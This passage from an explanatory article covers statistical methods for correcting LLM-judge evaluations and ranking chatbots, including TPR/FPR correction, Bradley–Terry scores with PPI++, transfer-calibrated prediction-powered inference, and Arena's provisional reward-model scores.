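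Fiedler recommends that evaluators report TPR − FPR for each model, the gap between the two values, and a confidence interval for that gap. A large gap is a clear warning, but a gap of zero doesn't show that the judge treats both models alike. If the judge is 5 points more likely to pass any answer from the new model, good or bad, both rates rise by 5 points and their difference doesn't change. The good judge's corrected score for the new model would still be 7 points too high. A judge that favours its own answers could produce this pattern, so evaluators need to check TPR and FPR separately.

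Those checks require expert labels for the new model, which borrowing was supposed to avoid. Once the evaluator has those labels, the tuned estimate can use them directly. Borrowed rates make most sense for a long series of similar models, after labels for several of them have shown that the judge's rates hardly vary.

### Ranking many models

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank dozens of models from votes on pairs of responses. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into one score per model. If A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

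probability that B beats A = 1/(1 + e^(s_A − s_B))

Two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a model that leads by 1.1 has a three-in-four chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one model's score at zero and fits the rest by logistic regression.

Boyeau and colleagues can therefore use the PPI++ method for logistic regression. A judge votes on every pair of responses, and people vote on a few of them. The method chooses the scores that minimise the corrected loss, with the human votes as labels and the judge's votes as predictions. With only two models, A and B, this amounts to correcting the win rate. Suppose people prefer B in 55% of the labelled pairs, and the judge prefers B in 62% of those pairs and 60% of the unlabelled ones. With a weight of 0.5, B's corrected win rate is 54%, and its score is higher than A's by ln(0.54/0.46) ≈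 0.16.

One test of the method used about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 language models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The tuned estimate raised the effective sample size by 20% to 25%, and its rankings were closer to those from all the votes. With 200 labelled votes, the gain was between 20% and 35%, depending on the judge.

A later test was less favourable. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, also ranked the 20 most-compared models on Chatbot Arena, but used the much weaker Llama 3 8B as the judge. With fewer than 500 human votes, the prediction-powered estimates became unstable. The regression has to estimate 19 scores, and 20 models form 190 pairs, so 200 votes provide only about one per pair. If a model has won all its labelled comparisons, its best-fitting score is infinite. A model that wins 80% of the time has an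 11% chance of winning ten comparisons out of ten. PPI++ sets its weight using provisional scores, so extreme scores also make the weight unreliable.

With 500 votes or more, PPI++ matched or beat the classical estimate. At 2,000 votes, it increased the effective sample size by 11%. The difference from the earlier result may come from the weaker judge or from fitting details. An evaluator with only a few hundred votes would be safer comparing fewer models, or estimating each model's win rate against a common opponent, which is a simple mean and stays finite.

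Vadlamani and colleagues' own method adapts an existing predictor to a new population. Using cross-fitting, it trains a simple model on the labelled items to predict the original predictor's errors. It then weights the original prediction and the learned correction separately. Either weight can be zero, so in large samples the result is never less precise than the classical estimate or PPI++.

The method works best when the errors follow a clear pattern. In estimates of 2012 bicycle rentals using a model trained on 2011 data, 100 labels gave the precision of about 470 labels with PPI++ and about 720 with the new method. Rankings improved much less. In a comparison of six chatbots with GPT-4 as the judge, the new method gained 15% over the classical estimate with 100 human votes, and PPI++ gained 10%. With 500 votes, both gained 7%.

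Correcting every score can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots with the error-rate correction, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw scores gave the right order in none of 100 random splits, and corrected scores did so in 37. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, raw scores gave the right order in 86 splits and corrected scores in 46. GPT-4.1's errors were small enough to leave the order intact, but noise in the estimated error rates changed it. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, corrected scores were right in 75 splits and raw scores in 61.

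A newly released model has no human votes, so Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, gives it a provisional score from a reward model, which it trained on millions of past votes to predict which response people would prefer. For models released after April 2026, these scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the later scores from live votes. Predictions of which of two models would win were right more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points. A high rank correlation across a wide range of models is little evidence that the scores rank similar models correctly, and the top models often have similar scores.

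The provisional score isn't corrected with human votes on the new model, so it includes any upward bias in the automatic rater's scores that is specific to that model. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes estimating the likely size of that error from earlier models that both people and the automatic rater have scored. This assumes that the rater's errors on the new model resemble its errors on the earlier ones, which is hardest to justify when the new model is better than all of them.
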